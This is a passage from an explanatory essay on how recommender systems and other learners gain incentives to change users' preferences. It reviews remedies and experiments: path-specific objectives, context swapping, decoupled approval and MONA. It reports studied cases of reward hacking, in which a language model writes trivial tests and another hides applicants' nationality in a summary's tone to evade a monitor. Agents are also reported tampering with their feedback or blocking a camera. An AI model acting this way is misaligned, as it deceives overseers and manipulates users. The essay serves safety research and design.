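| Next choice only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-term, penalised, trained on the imitation | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items that its users would on balance have disliked if their tastes had stayed the same or had developed under a random feed. With the penalty, it recommended items that they would on balance have liked in both cases. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a platform would probably disagree.

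A recommender trained on the sum predictably does well on it. The last row is more informative, because the penalised recommender did nearly as well without training on the true users. But the conditions were favourable. Half of the network's training data came from a feed that was random 80 percent of the time, which is close to the default it had to predict. Carroll and colleagues also gave the network the correct choice model in these runs, and they expect real users to require much more, and more varied, data.

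### How an error restores the incentive

An error in the forecast of preferences will make the recommender serve the wrong tastes, but it doesn't by itself restore the incentive to change users' preferences, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the recommender's action.

An error about how users with those assumed preferences respond to posts is more dangerous. In the panda example, five panda posts get 0.66 clicks from users who stay cold to pandas, and five cat posts get 0.97. The change of opinion adds 1.34 clicks to the panda posts. Suppose the user model wrongly attributes a share $m$ of those extra clicks to the panda posts' own appeal. The panda posts then score $0.66+1.34m$, which exceeds the cat posts' score once $m$ is above about 23 percent. The recommender then goes back to changing users' opinions, even though its diagram has no path through them.

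Carroll and colleagues' results contain an error in this direction. The learned model estimated the value of the items that the unpenalised long-term recommender got users to choose at 2.05, when their true value, judged by random-feed preferences, was −1.09. The model still ranked penalised recommenders above unpenalised ones, as Carroll and colleagues emphasise. But it misranked two penalised recommenders. It scored the one trained on the model at 15.15 and the one trained on the true users at 14.87, when their true scores were 15.52 and 16.05. The gap is small, but it is what we would expect if a recommender learns to exploit its model's mistakes.

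### A reminder to go to sleep

Another defect of the log is that the recommender determines what goes into it. If a feed never shows someone jazz, her clicks provide no evidence of whether she likes it. When her clicks change, the cause may be a change in the feed rather than in her preferences.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which this seems to have happened. One of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers it was late and time for bed. For a week in spring 2022, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip, so it affected at most about one in 400 of the videos in a day's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

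The clips were meant to reduce late-night viewing, but use of the app between 1 and 5 a.m. rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. Night use was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later, long after the boost had ended.

Luo and colleagues think that most of the clips' lasting effect came through the recommender, rather than from a lasting change in people's taste for celebrities or late nights. In their account, the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The clips led to informative clicks, the recommender updated its estimates of these users' preferences, and their feeds changed. Over the following eight weeks, games took up 3.9 percent more of the feed than in the control group, and books 2.4 percent less.

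To separate the feed from its users, Luo and colleagues divide viewing into what the recommender offered and the fraction of it that people watched:

$$\text{played}=\text{recommended}\times\text{conversion rate}.$$

The recommender offered more of the categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign. Conversion rates also rose, but across almost all categories, with no clear link to celebrities. A new taste for celebrities should have raised them mainly in related categories. Viewing of live broadcasts, which this recommender doesn't rank, did not change. This is evidence against people having grown more attached to the app.

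This evidence is indirect because Luo and colleagues infer the recommender's update from changes in the feed. They can't fully rule out that greater attachment to the platform is part of the explanation. They also report that the share of celebrity content rose most for users who had seen a moderate amount of it before, as their theory predicts, but those estimates aren't statistically significant.

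Estimating a default by fitting a drift rule to the number of games people watched in such a log would overstate how much their interest in games grew, because part of the increase in viewing came from a feed that offered more games. Randomisation alone doesn't fix this, because the experiment changed both the users and the recommender's model of them. A platform could separate the two effects by later showing both groups the same randomly chosen test posts and comparing their clicks.

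### One post per user

Data from users who have seen only one post would be free of the feed's earlier influence, but such data are scarce. An average user of the platform that Luo and colleagues studied gets about 400 videos a day, so even on a newcomer's first day only about one response in 400 qualifies. Platforms also have little reason to collect such data deliberately, because they would have to send people away after a single video.

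To learn how tastes develop, the designer has to follow people over time, and the feed they get during that time affects the data. Giving random recommendations to a small group of users would help, especially if the default is itself a random feed. The designer could then compare the forecast with how that group's choices develop. This would check the forecast for the group as a whole, but no one could check it for a user who got a different feed.

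## Removing the incentive through the training procedure

Some training methods limit the feedback that reaches the recommender, so that when a post changes a user's tastes, the resulting clicks don't count towards that post. These methods don't need a forecast of how users' preferences would have developed.

### Rewarding only the present click

In one-step training, the recommender learns only from the user's response to the post it is showing. In the panda example, it shows a cat because the user has a 0.5 probability of clicking on it, compared with 0.4 for a first panda. If seeing the panda would make the user a panda fan, the later clicks don't count toward that post's score. The designer doesn't have to choose a default or decide which parts of the user's mind to protect.

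Training a recommender on one step at a time also removes all other long-term gains. It picks a misleading headline that gets 0.6 clicks over a good article that gets 0.55, because it isn't rewarded for return visits.

One-step training also leaves side effects in place, as the next-choice recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation showed.

### How an outer loop restores the incentive

It is hard to ensure that a recommender optimises only one step at a time. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how other parts of the training procedure can undo this restriction. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own data, for instance by making its users more predictable.

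The incentive for a behaviour is called *hidden* if the behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it wouldn't. One-step training hides the incentive to change users' tastes. Changing them would still improve performance, so any part of the training procedure that responds to that improvement can reveal the incentive again.

The main example is population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, an *outer loop* replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Although each learner optimises only the present step, one that happened to make its users easier to serve will score well at the next comparison, and the outer loop will copy it.

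A company does much the same if it tests several versions of its ranker on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the version with the most clicks. A version that turns people into panda fans in the first week has three more weeks to collect the resulting clicks, even if it was trained only to get the next click.

### Testing for a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues devised two "unit tests", very simple problems in which any learner that can detect the incentive should act on it. One is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the previous round:

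| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round and one that always cooperates gets 0, but a learner that optimises only the present round should defect. Cooperating is like showing a less appealing post today to create a taste that brings more reward tomorrow. The designers therefore want the learner to defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

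Simple learners without an outer loop almost always passed, but with population-based training, large populations often failed. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that does unusually well by cooperating, and frequent comparisons give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Some populations failed even when the outer loop compared learners after every round, so that each comparison covered only one reward. To see how this can happen, suppose five learners are all cooperating and scoring 0, and one switches to defecting. It scores 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. If the original defector keeps defecting, it scores −0.5 in each later round because it also defected in the round before. The cooperators still score 0, so these later comparisons count against it.

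In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict next time. Here too, learners with an outer loop often made less accurate predictions in order to improve later ones, while learners without an outer loop almost never did.

Training can reveal the incentive even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, and it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. They had to choose the starting conditions, since otherwise the learner always defected. The failure comes from the data, because a learner that rarely changes its behaviour sees defection mostly after defection, where its reward is −0.5, and cooperation mostly after cooperation, where its reward is 0. Cooperation therefore looks at least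 as good, although defecting gives a higher reward in any given round.

A one-step recommender can make the same mistake if its log comes from users who all saw five pandas, since most of the panda clicks then come from users who grew to like pandas by seeing them. Designers therefore have to check where the training data come from as well as how many future steps the reward covers.

### Context swapping

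Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* to hide the incentive again. The designer runs several learners in several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve one copy, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit. This lowers the first learner's score relative to the others, so the outer loop is less likely to copy it. If there are more copies than steps between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop next compares scores.

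In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The worst exception was a population of ten with a comparison after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In every run, swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

Changing the training procedure did not remove the incentive in the simulated recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. A single type of user usually came to dominate the audience within a few hundred steps. When recommenders of equal accuracy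 were compared, the outer loop increased these changes only for those that were right more than 60 percent of the time and reduced them for less accurate ones.

The simulation assumes that users grow fonder of whatever they see, so it shows how selection can speed up this effect but not how strong the effect is in real people. Adding context swapping did not significantly change the drift. It mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop.

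Farquhar and colleagues explain this by treating context swapping as a restricted version of a trusted-policy default. When a recommender arrives at a new copy, the preferences it finds there were shaped by other recommenders' actions rather than its own. This holds only until the rotation brings it back to a copy it has already served, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. Suppose that converting a user loses a recommender 2 clicks today, and that the new panda fan then gives one extra click a day to whichever recommender is serving them. If 20 recommenders take turns, the one that converted the user gets one of those clicks every 20 days. Over a month it gets back 1 click, which is less than it lost. Over 100 days it gets back 5, so a recommender that maximises its own clicks over that period still gains from the conversion.

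The copies also start out alike but then develop separately, whereas a proper default starts from the present user's tastes at each decision. After a few hundred steps, one copy may be full of football fans and another full of cooks, and a recommender that has just left the football fans has learned little about how to serve the cooks. Krueger and colleagues themselves consider the method unsuitable for this environment because the best recommendations diverge between copies.

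A company could still use the idea when it compares versions of its ranker. If it picked a version at random on each visit, instead of giving each user the same one for a month, all the versions would share the clicks from any new taste, so none would win the comparison by having created that taste. But a version that earned return visits through good service would also get only part of the credit for them.

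### Feedback on a different action

While context swapping separates a recommender from the users it has changed, decoupled approval separates the action a system takes from the action it gets feedback on. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes the method for systems that can interfere with their own feedback. One of its examples is a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. The assistant could get better ratings by making the user easier to satisfy.

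At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the user to rate the other, called the query. Training then makes the policy more or less likely to choose the query action, depending on the rating. The rating should cover the action's long-term consequences, so the system never has to plan beyond the current step.

Suppose a user would rate a recipe 6 and a flattering quiz 4, but seeing the quiz puts her in a good mood that adds 3 to any rating she gives. If the recommender asks her to rate whatever it has just shown, the quiz gets 7 and the recipe 6. Now suppose it chooses which item to ask about independently of which item it shows, and shows the quiz half the time. Her mood then adds 1.5 on average to both ratings, so the recipe gets 7.5 and the quiz 5.5, and the recipe keeps its 2-point lead.

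In general, let $k$ be the query in state $s$, $\delta(s,k)$ the user's true approval and $c_{s'}$ the distortion in the state $s'$ that follows the action actually taken. If the policy $\pi_\theta$ has settings $\theta$, the average update satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

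The distortion drops out because it is independent of the query and the gradient term averages to zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
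| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for policy-gradient agents. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 percent. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from optimising one step at a time. Agents trained on approval of their own actions didn't seek out the blocks, but tampered when they came across them. Decoupling reduced this tampering to the rate of an agent that gains nothing by moving the blocks. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which escaped the detector in 46 percent of episodes. A neural network with access to the true rewards supplied the approval, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work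 with human judgment.

The proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the query is about. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic distortions don't do this, and changes of taste usually don't either. Suppose a user rates cats 5 and pandas 4, but rates pandas 10 after seeing one. If the recommender shows pandas a share $p$ of the time, the average rating is 5 for cats and $4+6p$ for pandas. Pandas have the higher average once $p$ exceeds one sixth, and training then makes the recommender show them more often. A recommender that starts below one sixth learns to show cats. As with Taylor and Olah's rule, the result depends on where training starts, because the current policy is the default.

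Asking the user to rate each post before showing it would keep that post from affecting its own rating. Uesato and colleagues describe such a scheme but call it impractical because a person would have to respond before every action. The scheme also wouldn't undo the effects of earlier posts.

### MONA

One-step training needs some substitute for the long-term value it ignores. In myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, that substitute is an overseer's judgment. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose it as a defence against *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. In state $s_i$, the system picks the action $a$ that maximises

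$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

For a feed, $r^I$ could be the present click and $r^A$ an editor's bonus. If the editor expects the good article to bring readers back and adds 0.3 to its score, the article scores 0.85 and the headline 0.6, so the recommender shows the article.

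The paper's Theorem 3.1 shows that, in this set-up, a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive over the current state, reward and approval when it acts, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent differs because its objective doesn't include later rewards, so no causal path runs through later states to anything it is maximising. A user's future tastes are part of a later state, so by the theorem a MONA recommender would have no incentive to change them.

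### The MONA experiments

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA on reward hacking in three small settings, none of which involved a recommender.

In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easier to write. It scored highly in training but badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards but did not use the reward for the code to train the test-writing step. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but better on the separate tests. Each method was run with ten random seeds.

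In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It almost never triggered the monitor, with penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

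The last experiment used a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and be rewarded twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. Adding noise to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable at the task. A somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without reward hacking, but lengthening it further brought the hacking back. Such a compromise might be harder to find for a recommender, since a horizon of two posts was already enough to make showing pandas rewarding.

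*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network version of the grid world, using the original researchers' released data. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent; with MONA, it never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with learned classifiers. The best of the resulting agents never hacked the reward but behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings were run only once. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Heath suggests recommendation as a future test and expects the main difficulty to be finding an approval signal that captures value to the user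 instead of engagement.

### Who approves, and on what evidence

Theorem 3.1 leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the current approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't expect MONA to prevent a chatbot from flattering its users, which takes only one step. If the user is the recommender's approver and rates a post after seeing it, a post that changes the user's standards can raise its own approval. MONA removes the incentive to change preferences only if the recommender can't influence the approver's preferences within the step. An editor who never uses the feed would meet this condition better than the user would, and so would a frozen model of the user's original preferences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe the redesign by Everitt and colleagues, which uses such a model, as a special case of MONA with no immediate reward.

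The approval also must not be based on observed results. In the loan setting, the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and checking whether the copy's decision was right. The model again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

This mistake would be easy to make with a feed. A recommender that optimised a forecast of listening habits, like Spotify's, one step at a time would look just like MONA, but the forecast would reward changing listeners' tastes if it were built from data on which songs had led to lasting habits. Paying experts to predict next month's clicks would have the same result, since good experts would account for changes in taste.

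An independent editor can also approve of changing users' preferences. If the editor thinks users would benefit from liking pandas and adds more than 0.1 to the panda post's score, the recommender will show pandas and convert users. This may be welcome, but it again requires someone to judge which preferences are good, and the path-specific objective was meant to avoid that judgment.

### What each method gives up

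The two running examples separate the methods. The path-specific objective in the table protects preferences and leaves loyalty unprotected.

| Training objective | Headline or good article | Cats or pandas | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term clicks | Article | Pandas | A way to learn from delayed clicks |
| Present click only | Headline | Cats | Data free of earlier influence |
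| MONA | Article if its bonus exceeds 0.05 | Cats unless the panda bonus exceeds 0.1 | An independent judgment of each post's long-term value |
| Path-specific objective | Article | Cats | A causal model of users and a forecast of their preferences |

Under one-step training, the recommender does no long-term planning. With MONA, the overseer does the planning, so the recommender loses only the long-term gains that the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues illustrate this loss with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but was brilliant. They doubt that a system trained with MONA could have learned the move. They also don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think designers can still detect and correct reward hacking in them. A path-specific objective gives up only the gains that come through preferences, so the recommender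 can still learn for itself that good articles bring readers back.

That precision depends on the designer's diagram and user model, and errors in either can restore the incentive. One-step training with clean data blocks every path through later behaviour, including any missing from the diagram. It also removes the incentive to fill the audience with people who are easy to please, which protecting preferences alone does not. One-step training with an independent approver therefore seems the safer choice for an operator who can't estimate how preferences would have developed, provided the approver can recognise good service.

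The procedure for selecting models also has to follow the objective the designer chooses. In the recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective in the outer loop. They scored each recommender as if users' preferences had followed the default, then used the scores to decide which recommenders to copy.

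## Testing for preference change that remains

A recommender trained with a path-specific objective gains nothing by changing what its users like, but the posts it shows may still change their preferences. Finding out by how much requires measurement, which researchers have so far done only with simulated users.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues used a simulation built by Krueger and colleagues, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the program draws ten users, picking loyal types more often, and the recommender chooses an article for each. A click raises the loyalty of that type of user by 0.03. Merely seeing an article raises the type's interest in that kind of article by 0.003, and the program then rescales the interests.

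Each run lasted 2,000 steps in 20 copies of this world. The recommenders were small neural networks, and the path-specific objective affected only the outer loop that decided which networks to copy. Farquhar and colleagues compared the three defaults (a random feed, a drift rule and each user's initial preferences) with ordinary training, context swapping and a recommender that chose at random and never learned. They ran 100 random seeds and measured how far the mix of users' interests moved from its starting point.

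| Recommender | Drift in preferences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Faster than with any of the three defaults | Similar to the path-specific versions |
| Path-specific, three defaults | Slower, and marginally slowest with the random-feed default | Similar to ordinary training |
| Context swapping | Slow at first, then faster | Low at first, then improved |
| Random choice | Some | Does not learn |

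Loyalties, which the objective did not protect, changed about as fast under every method. Computing the path-specific score added less than 15 percent to the training time.

The comparison between ordinary and path-specific training is informative because the two were about equally accurate. When accuracy differs, a recommender can seem to protect users' preferences only because it is bad at finding articles they like. This happened early in the context-swapping run, because moving recommenders between copies slowed their learning. Once they became accurate, preferences drifted faster.

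The remaining drift comes from the simulation's rule that people grow fonder of whatever they see. Over 100 posts, a recommender that always shows a user their favourite kind of article raises that one interest by 0.3 before rescaling, while one that chooses at random raises each of the ten interests by about 0.03. An accurate recommender therefore changes preferences quickly, whatever its incentives.

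Choosing articles at random also changes users' interests. Ten random articles cover all ten kinds only about once in 2,800 tries, so some interests grow more than others by chance. Showing every kind equally would still make a user's preferences less distinct. If a user's interests in two subjects are 3 and 1, and each gains one point, they become 4 and 2.

In the ice cream experiment, Farquhar and colleagues could calculate a corrected return that included the harm. They offer no corrected return for the recommender experiment because they don't know what would be desirable for users' preferences. The recommender experiment therefore measures how much preferences changed but not whether the change was bad.

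### Why stability is hard to prove

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues say that their simulated world is not stable.

A single example of users' preferences getting worse under recommendations that nobody aimed at them is enough to show that those preferences aren't stable under such recommendations. Proving stability is much harder, because a delicate state is manipulable by definition. Some sequence of posts would harm it, and a recommender with no incentive to cause harm might show that sequence by chance.

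Suppose there are ten kinds of post, and one specific sequence of five would turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. A random feed would show that sequence in one in every 100,000 runs of five posts. A feed that follows the user's tastes might show it to everybody who likes the first post, if each post makes the next one appealing. The same user's preferences can therefore be stable under one feed and unstable under another, which is why Farquhar and colleagues call proof of stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree".

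They think that, besides political beliefs, systems that can be isolated, such as the program that computes a reward, may be reasonably stable. But they also describe how beliefs could be unstable. The content that most interests a user, given their present view of the world, may also radicalise them.

### Pandas that are popular anyway

One change to the example of cats and pandas produces this failure. Suppose users who are cold towards pandas click a panda post with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4. Five cat posts still average 0.969 clicks. With opinions held cold, five panda posts now average

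$$0.55 + 0.55^2 + 0.55^3 + 0.55^4 + 0.55^5 \approx 1.161.$$

So the path-specific objective favours pandas, and 55 percent of users click the first one and change their opinion. The recommender gets 2.75 clicks per user, but its objective counts only 1.161, the same number it would count if nobody's opinion ever changed.

A recommender trained on ordinary clicks would show the same five pandas and convert the same 55 percent, so removing the incentive has no effect on users. One-step training would not help either, because a panda now beats a cat on the first post.

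Carey and colleagues anticipated this problem when they wrote that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. In Armstrong and Gorman's mace game, the proxy was the player's knowledge. Here it is the immediate appeal of the posts, because the posts people most want to click today are also the ones that convert them.

### Impact incentives

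Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover such cases. An agent has one on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy makes $W$ turn out differently from how it would have under a baseline policy, whether or not the agent benefits. With $\delta$ for a measure of distance, $\pi'$ for the baseline policy and $c>0$ for a threshold, the condition is that every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})\big] > c.$$

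(The thesis as printed restricts the definition to variables that the decision can't affect. This conflicts with the theorem that follows it and looks like a misprint.)

In the new panda example, let $W$ be the user's opinion and let the baseline be five cats. The distance is 1 if the user's opinion under the recommender's policy differs from their opinion under the baseline, and 0 otherwise. The only optimal policy under the path-specific objective is five pandas, which gives 55 percent of users a different opinion than the baseline would have. The recommender therefore has an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.55. In the original example, the best policy under that objective was the baseline itself, so the distance was zero.

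The test on the graph is looser than the one for an instrumental control incentive. Carey proves that a diagram admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if the decision has directed paths to both that variable and some utility node. The two paths may be separate. If the decision can't affect the variable, the variable is the same under every policy. If the decision can't affect the utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so not every optimal policy changes the variable. When both paths exist, Carey constructs a case in which the decision is copied to both the variable and the utility node, so the agent can't get its utility without changing the variable.

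This test needs a diagram with two separate nodes, one for the user's actual opinion, which the posts affect, and one for the assumed opinion that enters the score. An analyst who used the scoring diagram instead would wrongly rule out any impact, because the designer removed its arrow from posts to opinions.

When drawn this way, the causal graph of nearly every feed admits an impact incentive, because posts affect both the score and the user, so the graph is seldom reassuring. The important question is how large the impact is, and answering it requires data about real people.

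### Evidence from real feeds

None of the following experiments used a path-specific recommender. They do show how far people's attitudes move when somebody changes their feed.

In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching on the algorithm moved political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations among the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed. If attitudes follow a bell curve, this shift would move the average person to about the 55th percentile. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shares with a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 41 and 33 percent, respectively. An index of party allegiance and hostility between the parties barely changed.

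*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved those posts up or down in people's feeds for ten days. According to Northeastern University, people who saw fewer of these posts felt two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt two points cooler.

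Results on YouTube were closer to zero. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes", and found limited effects on polarization. Participants watched videos on a custom-built interface for an average of 23 minutes and then answered a survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

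| Experiment | Participants | Length | Change to the feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 | About 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on | Attitudes 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 | About 7 weeks | Algorithm switched off | 0.017 standard deviations, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 10 days | Hostile posts moved up or down | 2 points out of 100 |
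| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 | 23 minutes on average | Filter bubbles and rabbit holes | Limited |

Taken together, the two experiments on X are roughly what we would expect if hostility between the parties were like a puzzle box, manipulable but fairly stable. Hostility hardly changed when people spent seven weeks with an algorithm that X had built for its own purposes, but it changed within ten days when researchers deliberately reranked the relevant posts. The comparison is loose, since the experiments took place in different years with different participants and measures.

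Views on policy and current events look less stable. Whether the result on X refutes their stability depends on whether the influence was unaimed and whether the shift was bad, and the experiment couldn't settle either question. Nobody outside the company knows whether changed opinions helped to raise engagement, and people will judge the shift according to their politics. Gauthier and colleagues find signs that Republicans and independents account for the effect and that Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample is too small to test this reliably.

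The YouTube result is reassuring about a single sitting but is weak evidence about a feed that someone opens every day for years. All three projects measured political attitudes, which many other people are trying to influence. Fewer people are trying to influence a taste for very short videos, so it could well be easier to shift.

### Users who notice

People may also protect their own preferences. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who click less once they notice that their opinions have moved. Leaving out the influence of friends, a user who starts with opinion $x_0$ and sees a post with position $u$ moves from $x$ to

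$$\alpha x_0+\beta x+(1-\alpha-\beta)u \quad\text{after a click, or}\quad \frac{\alpha x_0+\beta x}{\alpha+\beta}\quad\text{without one.}$$

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$, the user's opinion starts at 0, and every post is at 1. A user who always clicks ends up with an opinion of about 0.29. A reactive user halves their chance of clicking whenever their opinion is more than, say, 0.1 from where it started. The first click moves their opinion to 0.2, so they start clicking less. They eventually click so rarely that their opinion returns almost to 0. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that the probability of clicking falls to zero if the posts and the opinions of the user's friends are far enough from the user's original opinion.

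This would make preferences more stable, but the model assumes some of that stability, because opinions drift back by themselves whenever the user stops clicking. The protection would also fail if every post were at 0.3 instead of 1, because the user's opinion would settle at about 0.09 and they would never react. And the model only covers people who want to stay as they are, whereas someone who has come to love pandas is unlikely to defend their old indifference.

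### Removing paths or penalising change

A designer who finds too much remaining drift could penalise it, as Carroll and colleagues did with their simulated users. Carey concludes that removing the path suits a designer who objects to a recommender manipulating people but is happy for them to discover new interests. A penalty suits a designer who knows how a variable should behave and wants to prevent any departure from that, whoever causes it. Carey gives the example of a platform where politically motivated creators are drawing users towards extremism. A path-specific objective gives the recommender no incentive to intervene, whereas a penalty for users becoming extreme gives it an incentive to suppress such content.

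The penalty gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive on the variable the designer wanted to protect. Suppose a user is about to visit the zoo and will come home loving pandas. If the penalty measures distance from her original tastes, the recommender can gain by putting her off pandas before the visit. If it measures distance from the tastes she would have had under the default, which include the effect of the zoo, the recommender can gain by making sure she comes to love them. A path-specific recommender does neither, and starts showing her pandas when she gets back.

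Penalties also have to compete with the reward. In the new panda example, an ordinary recommender gets 2.75 clicks from pandas and 0.969 from cats, and pandas convert 55 percent of users. A penalty stops it only if it exceeds

$$\frac{2.75-0.969}{0.55}\approx 3.24$$

clicks per convert. A designer could instead subtract the penalty from the path-specific score. The pandas' lead is then only $1.161-0.969$, so any penalty above about 0.35 is enough. The penalty no longer has to cancel the profit from converting users and only has to outweigh the pandas' immediate appeal.

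Combining the two seems better than using either alone when preferences are unstable. But someone then has to decide how bad it is for a user's preferences to change, and the recommender again has an incentive to control them.

The two remedies need similar information, because both compare the user with how they would have been under another policy. Carey points out that a penalty can avoid needing this information by comparing the distribution of preferences across two groups of users, which an experiment can measure. However, this comparison misses some changes. If half of all users love cats and half love pandas, and the feed switches every user's preference to the other animal, the distribution stays the same.

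Carey also mentions *quantilisation*, which keeps the recommender's choices close to those of a trusted feed instead of keeping users' tastes close to a baseline. It doesn't require measuring tastes, but it rules out harmless departures from the trusted feed.

### A test plan

Farquhar and colleagues suggest using agents with path-specific objectives to study side effects. If the objective works as intended, any change in preferences that such an agent causes is a side effect. An operator could run the following test:

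1. Assign users at random to four feeds, which are the path-specific recommender, the default, a random feed and a recommender with ordinary training.
2. At the start and then every few weeks, show all four groups the same randomly chosen test posts and record their responses. Ask about attitudes in a survey.
3. Compare the path-specific and ordinary recommenders at times when they are about equally accurate.
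4. Compare how far preferences have moved in each group.

If the default is a random feed, three groups are enough. The two versions of the panda example show how to read the results. The table gives the share of users who become panda fans within five posts. The random feed picks a cat or a panda with equal probability each time.

| Feed | First panda clicked with probability 0.40 | First panda clicked with probability 0.55 |
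|---|---|---|
| Default (five cats) | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 27% | 37% |
| Path-specific | 0% | 55% |
| Ordinary training | 40% | 55% |

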